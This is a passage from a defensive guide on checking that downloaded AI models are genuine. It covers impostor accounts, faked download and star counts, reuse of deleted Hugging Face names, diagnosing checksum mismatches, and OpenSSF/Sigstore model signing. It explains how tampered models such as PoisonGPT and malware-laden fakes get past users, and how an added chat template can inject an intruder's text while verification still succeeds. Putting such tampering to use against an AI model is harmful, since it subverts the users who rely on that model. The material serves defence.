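The safest route is to start at the developer's own website, reached from a bookmark or an address the user already knows, and follow its link to the model on the Hub. A link from the model's Hub page to the developer's website does not prove that the model is the developer's, as the copied model card shows. The user can also start from the developer's GitHub page or paper if they reach it independently.

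The user then compares the account name in the link with the one in the download command, character by character. Open-OSS and openai look different, but both are plausible account names for an open model from OpenAI. The PoisonGPT account's name differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. The Hub's mark for verified organisations is further evidence that an account is genuine, but its absence is only weak evidence of a fake, because few organisations had verified their web domains when Jiang and colleagues counted them. A creation date long after the announcement, or an account with no other models, is a reason to look more closely.

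Popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine because it is easy to fake. The false Privacy Filter topped the Hub's trending list. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic-looking patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The false qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads by October 28, although Pluto Security's researchers warn that this isn't the number of infected servers. GitHub stars are no better. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports a campaign in November 2026 whose accounts gave each other's repositories some 340,000 stars, roughly 200 each. Low numbers don't show that a model is fake either, because most genuine models have few downloads.

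Even the right name can lead to the wrong files. On the Hub, a deleted account's name becomes available again, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, explain. There are two versions of the problem:

1. The author deletes the account and its models. Requests for the old name fail with the error code 404 until somebody else registers the name and uploads a model under the same title. Then they succeed again, with the newcomer's files.
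2. The author transfers the models to a new account and deletes the old one. The Hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one (code 307), so nobody notices any change. If somebody registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and users get the newcomer's files, again without an interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from the Hub. On each service, they found models whose authors' accounts no longer existed, registered one of the names and uploaded a model of their own. Both services deployed it, which gave the researchers access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects with reusable names in their code. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and has since scanned for such models daily and blocked their deployment,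 but the researchers wrote that September that the underlying risk remained.

A user can find out whether an old name redirects with the Hub's Python library:

```
from huggingface_hub import HfApi
print(HfApi().model_info("OWNER/MODEL").id)
```

If the output shows a different owner, the model has moved, and the user should update the name in their code. If a name used to redirect and now doesn't, somebody may have taken it over. Pinning to a full commit hash also protects against this, because the new owner's repository won't contain the original commit. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a checked copy of the model in storage the user controls.

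### After a mismatch

Most mismatches have ordinary explanations, and a few quick checks can find many of them:

| Cause | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Pointer file instead of the weights | The file is about 135 bytes long |
| Incomplete download | The file is shorter than the size in its pointer |
| Web page saved instead of the file | The file starts with HTML, perhaps a login page |
| Different kind of hash | The lengths differ, or one value is a git hash or a Xet hash |
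| Changed line endings | Only small text files fail, usually in a clone on Windows |
| Different revision | The checksum matches the file in an older or newer commit |
| Converted or quantised copy | The file format or number format differs from the author's |
| Edited metadata | The tensors match although the files don't |

The last two causes need a different checksum, not a new download. For a quantised copy, the checksum has to come from whoever made the copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) covers 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories, from 61 publishers, so users of popular conversions often depend on a fairly small group.

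Metadata can change when an author prepares a file for release. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a test suite for models of physical systems, removed identifying details and information needed only to resume training from its model files, then republished them on September 26, 2026. This changed the hashes but not the models' parameters. *PDE-OBS* published lists matching each original hash to the new one and confirmed that 6,477 released model files agreed with their stated hashes. More authors could publish such lists, which let users trace an old file to its new version.

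If none of the quick checks explains the mismatch, the user should proceed in this order:

1. Don't load the model. Move the file to another folder and note its hash, the commit, the download address and the time. Deleting it would destroy the evidence.
2. Download the same commit again into an empty folder, without the mirror or proxy used before. If the new file matches, the first was probably damaged or altered on the way or on disk. If it has the same wrong hash, the file at the source differs from the one the author hashed.
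3. Search the repository's history for the published checksum. In a clone without the weights, this takes seconds:

```
for c in $(git log --all --format=%H -- FILE); do
    git show "$c:FILE" 2>/dev/null | grep -q "CHECKSUM" && echo "$c"
done
```

4. If the command prints an older commit, somebody replaced the file after the author made the checksum. The user can then read the commits since that one and compare the two versions of the weights. If it prints nothing, the author may have hashed a different format or a local copy, or somebody may have rewritten the history.
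5. Ask the author, preferably through their website or another channel that an intruder on the Hub wouldn't control. A useful report includes the file name, the full commit hash and both hashes. If the only response is a new checksum from the same Hub account, with no explanation, the question is still open.

Automated systems should also reject a file whose checksum doesn't match. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model on computers around the world, each computer that generated text for training hashed the weights it received. If the hash was wrong, the computer discarded the weights and tried the next version instead of downloading the same one again, which would probably have been out of date by the time it arrived.

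A user who has already loaded the file needs to know whether it could run code. Safetensors weights can't, so the user can stop using the model and continue the investigation. If the folder contained unfamiliar Python files or pickle weights, the machine may be compromised. HiddenLayer advised people who had run the fake Privacy Filter on Windows to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it, and to replace every password and access token stored there. They should not log in to anything from that machine before wiping it. Similar advice applies to the fake Qwen2 models, since some versions also gave the attacker access to the machine, and Antipov warns that this access may remain after the miner is removed.

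## Verifying signatures on whole models

A user who relies on published checksums has to find the right ones for every release. With a model signature, the user only has to learn once who the author is. The author signs a manifest that lists all the model's files with their hashes, and can store it anywhere, even beside the weights. An intruder with a stolen upload token could replace a shard and edit the manifest to match, but the edit would invalidate the signature, and the token doesn't let the intruder sign as the author. GPG-signed commits protect a git history in a similar way, but a model signature also works for a folder from a mirror or a colleague's hard drive.

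The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Its usual tool, model-signing, comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Google called version 1.0 stable in April 2025, but the package page for the current release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), still classifies the software as alpha.

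### From files to a signed bundle

The tool signs a model in four steps:

1. It hashes every file, normally with SHA-256. It can also hash large files in pieces, so that several processors share the work.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a manifest with a fixed layout.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one file, called a bundle. The default name is model.sig.

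A shortened manifest looks like this:

```
"subject":   [{"name": "example-model", "digest": {"sha256": "9c41..."}}]
"resources": [{"name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "51d0..."},
              {"name": "model-00001-of-00004.safetensors",
               "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "e7a2..."}, ...]
```

The hash under "subject" is a single value for the whole model, which the tool computes from the hashes of the files. The signature covers the following text:

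```
"DSSEv1" + length of type + type + length of manifest + manifest
```

The type identifies the kind of document that follows, so nobody can pass off a signature on some other document as a signature on a model. Signing this text takes a fraction of a second, and nearly all the time goes into hashing the weights.

If an author signed each file separately, an intruder could combine config.json from one release with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason for signing the files together. The signature bundle is separate from the model files, so the same method works for safetensors, GGUF and pickle. A converted or quantised copy needs a new signature from whoever made it.

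### Checking the bundle

To verify a model, the tool first checks that the signature is valid for the manifest and that the signer is the one the user named. It then hashes the local files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. It therefore catches a bad signature or the wrong signer before it starts hashing the weights.

These commands sign and verify with Sigstore, which is the default method:

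```
pip install model-signing==1.1.1
model_signing sign MODEL --signature model.sig
model_signing verify MODEL --signature model.sig \
    --identity SIGNER --identity_provider PROVIDER
```

These do the same with the author's own key:

```
openssl genpkey -algorithm EC -pkeyopt ec_paramgen_curve:P-256 -out key.priv
openssl pkey -in key.priv -pubout -out key.pub
model_signing sign key MODEL --private_key key.priv --signature model.sig
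model_signing verify key MODEL --signature model.sig --public_key key.pub
```

And this verifies a signature made with a certificate:

```
model_signing verify certificate MODEL --signature model.sig \
    --certificate_chain cert.pem
```

When Red Hat tried the Sigstore method on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, the tool printed "Verification succeeded". After Red Hat deleted config.json, the tool printed "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch", although the signature was still valid and only a file was missing.

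To find out which file is at fault, the user can turn the manifest into an ordinary checksum list:

```
jq -r .dsseEnvelope.payload model.sig | base64 -d |
  jq -r '.predicate.resources[] | "\(.digest)  \(.name)"' > /tmp/signed
cd MODEL && sha256sum --strict -c /tmp/signed
```

This works if the author hashed whole files with SHA-256. It can locate a fault, but it can't show that a model is free of tampering because it doesn't check the signature or look for extra files.

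Many verification failures are harmless, such as those caused by pointer files or a partial download. A folder made with `hf download --local-dir` contains an extra `.cache` folder, which the user can exclude by running the verification command from inside the model's folder with `--ignore-paths .cache`.

| What an intruder does | What fails |
|---|---|
| Changes a shard | The hash comparison |
| Changes a shard and the manifest | The signature |
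| Changes both and signs with their own account | The check of the signer |
| Adds a Python file | The comparison of the two lists |
| Deletes model.sig | Nothing, unless the user insists on a signature |
| Puts back an older release with its signature | Nothing |

The user needs a rule for each of the last two rows. If an author normally signs their models, the user should treat a missing signature as a failed check. The signature on an old release stays valid even after the author fixes a serious fault in the model, so the user also has to check which release they have, for instance by pinning a reviewed commit.

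### Skipping unsigned files

The option `--ignore_unsigned_files` makes the tool check only the files in the manifest. This prevents false alarms about notes, logs and cache folders, but it also lets an intruder add files without being detected.

Suppose an author signs a model whose chat template is in tokenizer_config.json. An intruder adds chat_template.jinja, which Transformers uses instead of the signed template. Verification with this option succeeds because every signed file is intact, even though the model now receives the intruder's text in every conversation. A new Python file, or safetensors weights added beside signed .bin weights, could go undetected in the same way.

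Excluding particular harmless paths is safer. IBM's *Signature verification* does this for Granite, with `--ignore-paths .git` and `--ignore-paths .gitattributes`. Model authors can also leave files out of the signature when they sign. An example in Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation omits README.md, so an intruder could alter the installation commands in the model card without breaking the signature.

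### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

With a long-lived key, the author keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. This is simple and needs no outside service. However, a thief who copies the private key can keep signing on their own computer, without leaving a trace, until users stop trusting the key.

A certificate is a statement by a certificate authority that a key belongs to an organisation. A company can run its own authority and replace individual keys without asking users to learn new ones. The command above takes a certificate chain but no signer's name, so the user should supply the author's own authority rather than a public one with thousands of customers. A self-signed certificate gives the user little more than the bare key would, because the author is vouching for their own key.

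Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. Signing works as follows, according to Sigstore's *Security model* and Sigstore's *Threat Model*:

1. The author logs in with Google, GitHub, Microsoft or another identity provider, which confirms the login to Sigstore. An automated job can use the identity of its workflow instead.
2. The author's computer creates a new pair of keys in memory.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that names the identity, the provider and the new public key. It is valid for about ten minutes. Fulcio also enters the certificate in a public log.
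4. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, a second public log, records the signature and certificate with the time.

The certificate will have expired by the time most users see it. The log entry proves that the author signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature years later.

| | Long-lived key | Certificate | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
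| What the user has to know | The public key | The certificate authority | The login identity and its provider |
| What a thief needs | The private key | The private key | Access to the login account |
| Public record of each signing | None | None | Yes |

Google recommends Sigstore as the default, mainly because most developers don't want to manage keys. That seems right for small projects, provided the author protects the login account with a second factor, which Sigstore can't check. A company that already keeps its keys in secure hardware may have less to gain from Sigstore, and the tool also supports such hardware.

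### What the public log reveals

Rekor builds a tree of hashes by hashing its entries, then hashing the results in pairs until one value is left, which it signs. Changing an old entry would change the final value, so anyone who saved an earlier final value could detect the change. Proving that an entry is in the log takes one hash per level of the tree. For a log with a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. The model-signing tool checks this proof automatically.

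The log contains the hash, signature and certificate, but not the model. An author can search it for their own identity and notice signatures they didn't make. An outsider can see when an identity signed and compare the logged hash with the hash of their own copy. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) introduced a copy of the log that researchers can query as a database. Authors who sign with a personal email address lose some privacy, because the address becomes public permanently.

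The log records a thief's signature just as it would the author's, and users who verify the model will see it pass. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, points out that the log is much less useful if nobody monitors it. The company worked on rekor-monitor, a program that checks the log for unexpected uses of an identity. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run it. A service that emails authors about new entries was still only a suggestion in December 2025.

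Model authors should test their monitor before relying on it. According to Sigstore's threat model, rekor-monitor can match identities in only one type of log entry, hashedrekord. Model signatures use a different envelope and may produce another type of entry. This limit may be out of date, since rekor-monitor has changed a lot, but signing a dummy model and waiting for the alert would show whether the monitor detects model signatures.

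The public log doesn't guarantee that every user gets the same model, although Google claims it does. An author could sign two versions and send the second only to selected users, and both would verify. The log would contain two entries, so an outsider could notice, but that wouldn't stop the second version from running.

### When a valid signature misleads

A signature is useful only if the user knows who should have signed the model. Suppose an intruder replaces a model, signs it with their own Google account and lists that account's address in the model card as the official signer. A user who copies the address into the command will get "Verification succeeded". For this reason, the tool has no default signer, and the user has to find the signer's identity on the author's website or in another place the intruder doesn't control.

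The signer's identity has to match exactly, and even a difference in capitals can make verification fail. IBM's page gives the Granite signer as granite.preview@ibm.com in a sentence and Granite.Preview@ibm.com in the command. The form in the command is the correct one. The identity provider matters too, because a dishonest or careless provider could confirm an address for someone who doesn't own it. If the author hasn't published an identity, the user can read the one in the bundle and require the same one next time. This detects a later change of signer but not a false signer at the start.

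A thief who controls the author's login account can get a genuine Sigstore certificate, and signatures made with it will pass every check on the user's side. The author might find out within hours by monitoring Sigstore's log, but otherwise may not find out until users complain. Because the log records when signatures were made, users can keep trusting those from before the theft and reject later ones. This is much harder with a stolen long-lived key, because the signature doesn't reliably show when it was made. Sigstore doesn't handle stolen accounts itself, so the author still has to tell users which signatures to reject.

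Authors can also sign a harmful model themselves, knowingly or not. Mir2k, the account behind the GGUF models with hidden malware, could have signed every file and passed every check. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) argues that users can stop trusting an identity that has made false claims. Losing that trust would deter IBM or NVIDIA, but hardly an attacker who can open a new account in minutes.

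In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders altered a program during production, and the company then signed it with its own certificate. The paper by the Coalition, an industry group, also cites this attack as a case of leaked signing keys, but it is a better example of an honest signer approving harmful files. A model could be altered in the same way between training and release, so the Coalition recommends signing it as soon as training ends and again at publication. Google acknowledges that even then, the method assumes nobody has compromised the training system.

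### Who signs models in late 2026

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. A list in Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* gives the date as July 2025, which may be when the signing was announced. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and users can download the signature with NVIDIA's command-line tool.

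NVIDIA's verification command leaves out the word `certificate`. Without it, version 1.1.1 would expect a Sigstore signature, so users should add the word, as in the command shown earlier. The instructions also have users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same service as the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so it is safer to save the certificate once and reuse that copy. NVIDIA's signature on Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the signed models, shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that Meta made them.

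IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore and its own login service. Its instructions are written for a git checkout that contains model.sig, so the signature is distributed with the model. IBM still calls the feature experimental and warns of changes that could break it.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) claims an integration with Kaggle but describes a prototype and an experiment. The planned design would sign each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is convenient, but Kaggle would control both the files and the logins. An intruder in Kaggle's systems could sign altered files as any uploader, and anyone who stole an author's upload credentials would probably get a valid signature automatically. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk from a malicious host, but this is true only if the host can't sign for the author.

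Red Hat's *rh-model-signing* describes the company's own build of the tool, which is available as a preview. Version 1.0.1 is dated April 27 (PyPI, 2026). The build can also sign models packaged as container images. Some of its options use hyphens (`--identity-provider`), so commands for one build don't always work in the other. Red Hat's issue tracker includes a request for a process to sign the company's packaged models, but the acceptance criteria are still undefined. This planned work doesn't show that users can verify those models today.

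The Hugging Face Hub accepts a signature like any other file but doesn't appear to verify it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues noted in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face showed whether an upload matched the model its developers had trained. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presented the model-signing library as ready for both sites to integrate, but Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced doing so. Nobody seems to have counted the signed models on the Hub, but they are probably a tiny share of the total.

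The common loading tools, including Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama, don't appear to verify model signatures by default, so users have to run the check themselves or add it to their scripts. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a program that verifies models automatically on servers managed with Kubernetes and prevents an application from starting if its model fails the check. The program was still alpha software, and it checks only applications that an administrator has labelled for checking.

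Official guidance calls for less than a full signature. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls on developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can verify them. The European standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for a technical specification in April 2025 and later for a European standard. The code is voluntary, and a developer could follow its hash provision by posting the hashes in the model's own repository, where an intruder could change them.

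The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to sign every model they produce, including fine-tuned and quantised versions, and users to verify the signatures as close to loading as possible. It specifically recommends the OMS format. Google and NVIDIA helped create OMS, and some of their employees helped edit the coalition's guidance, so the recommendation is informed but not independent.
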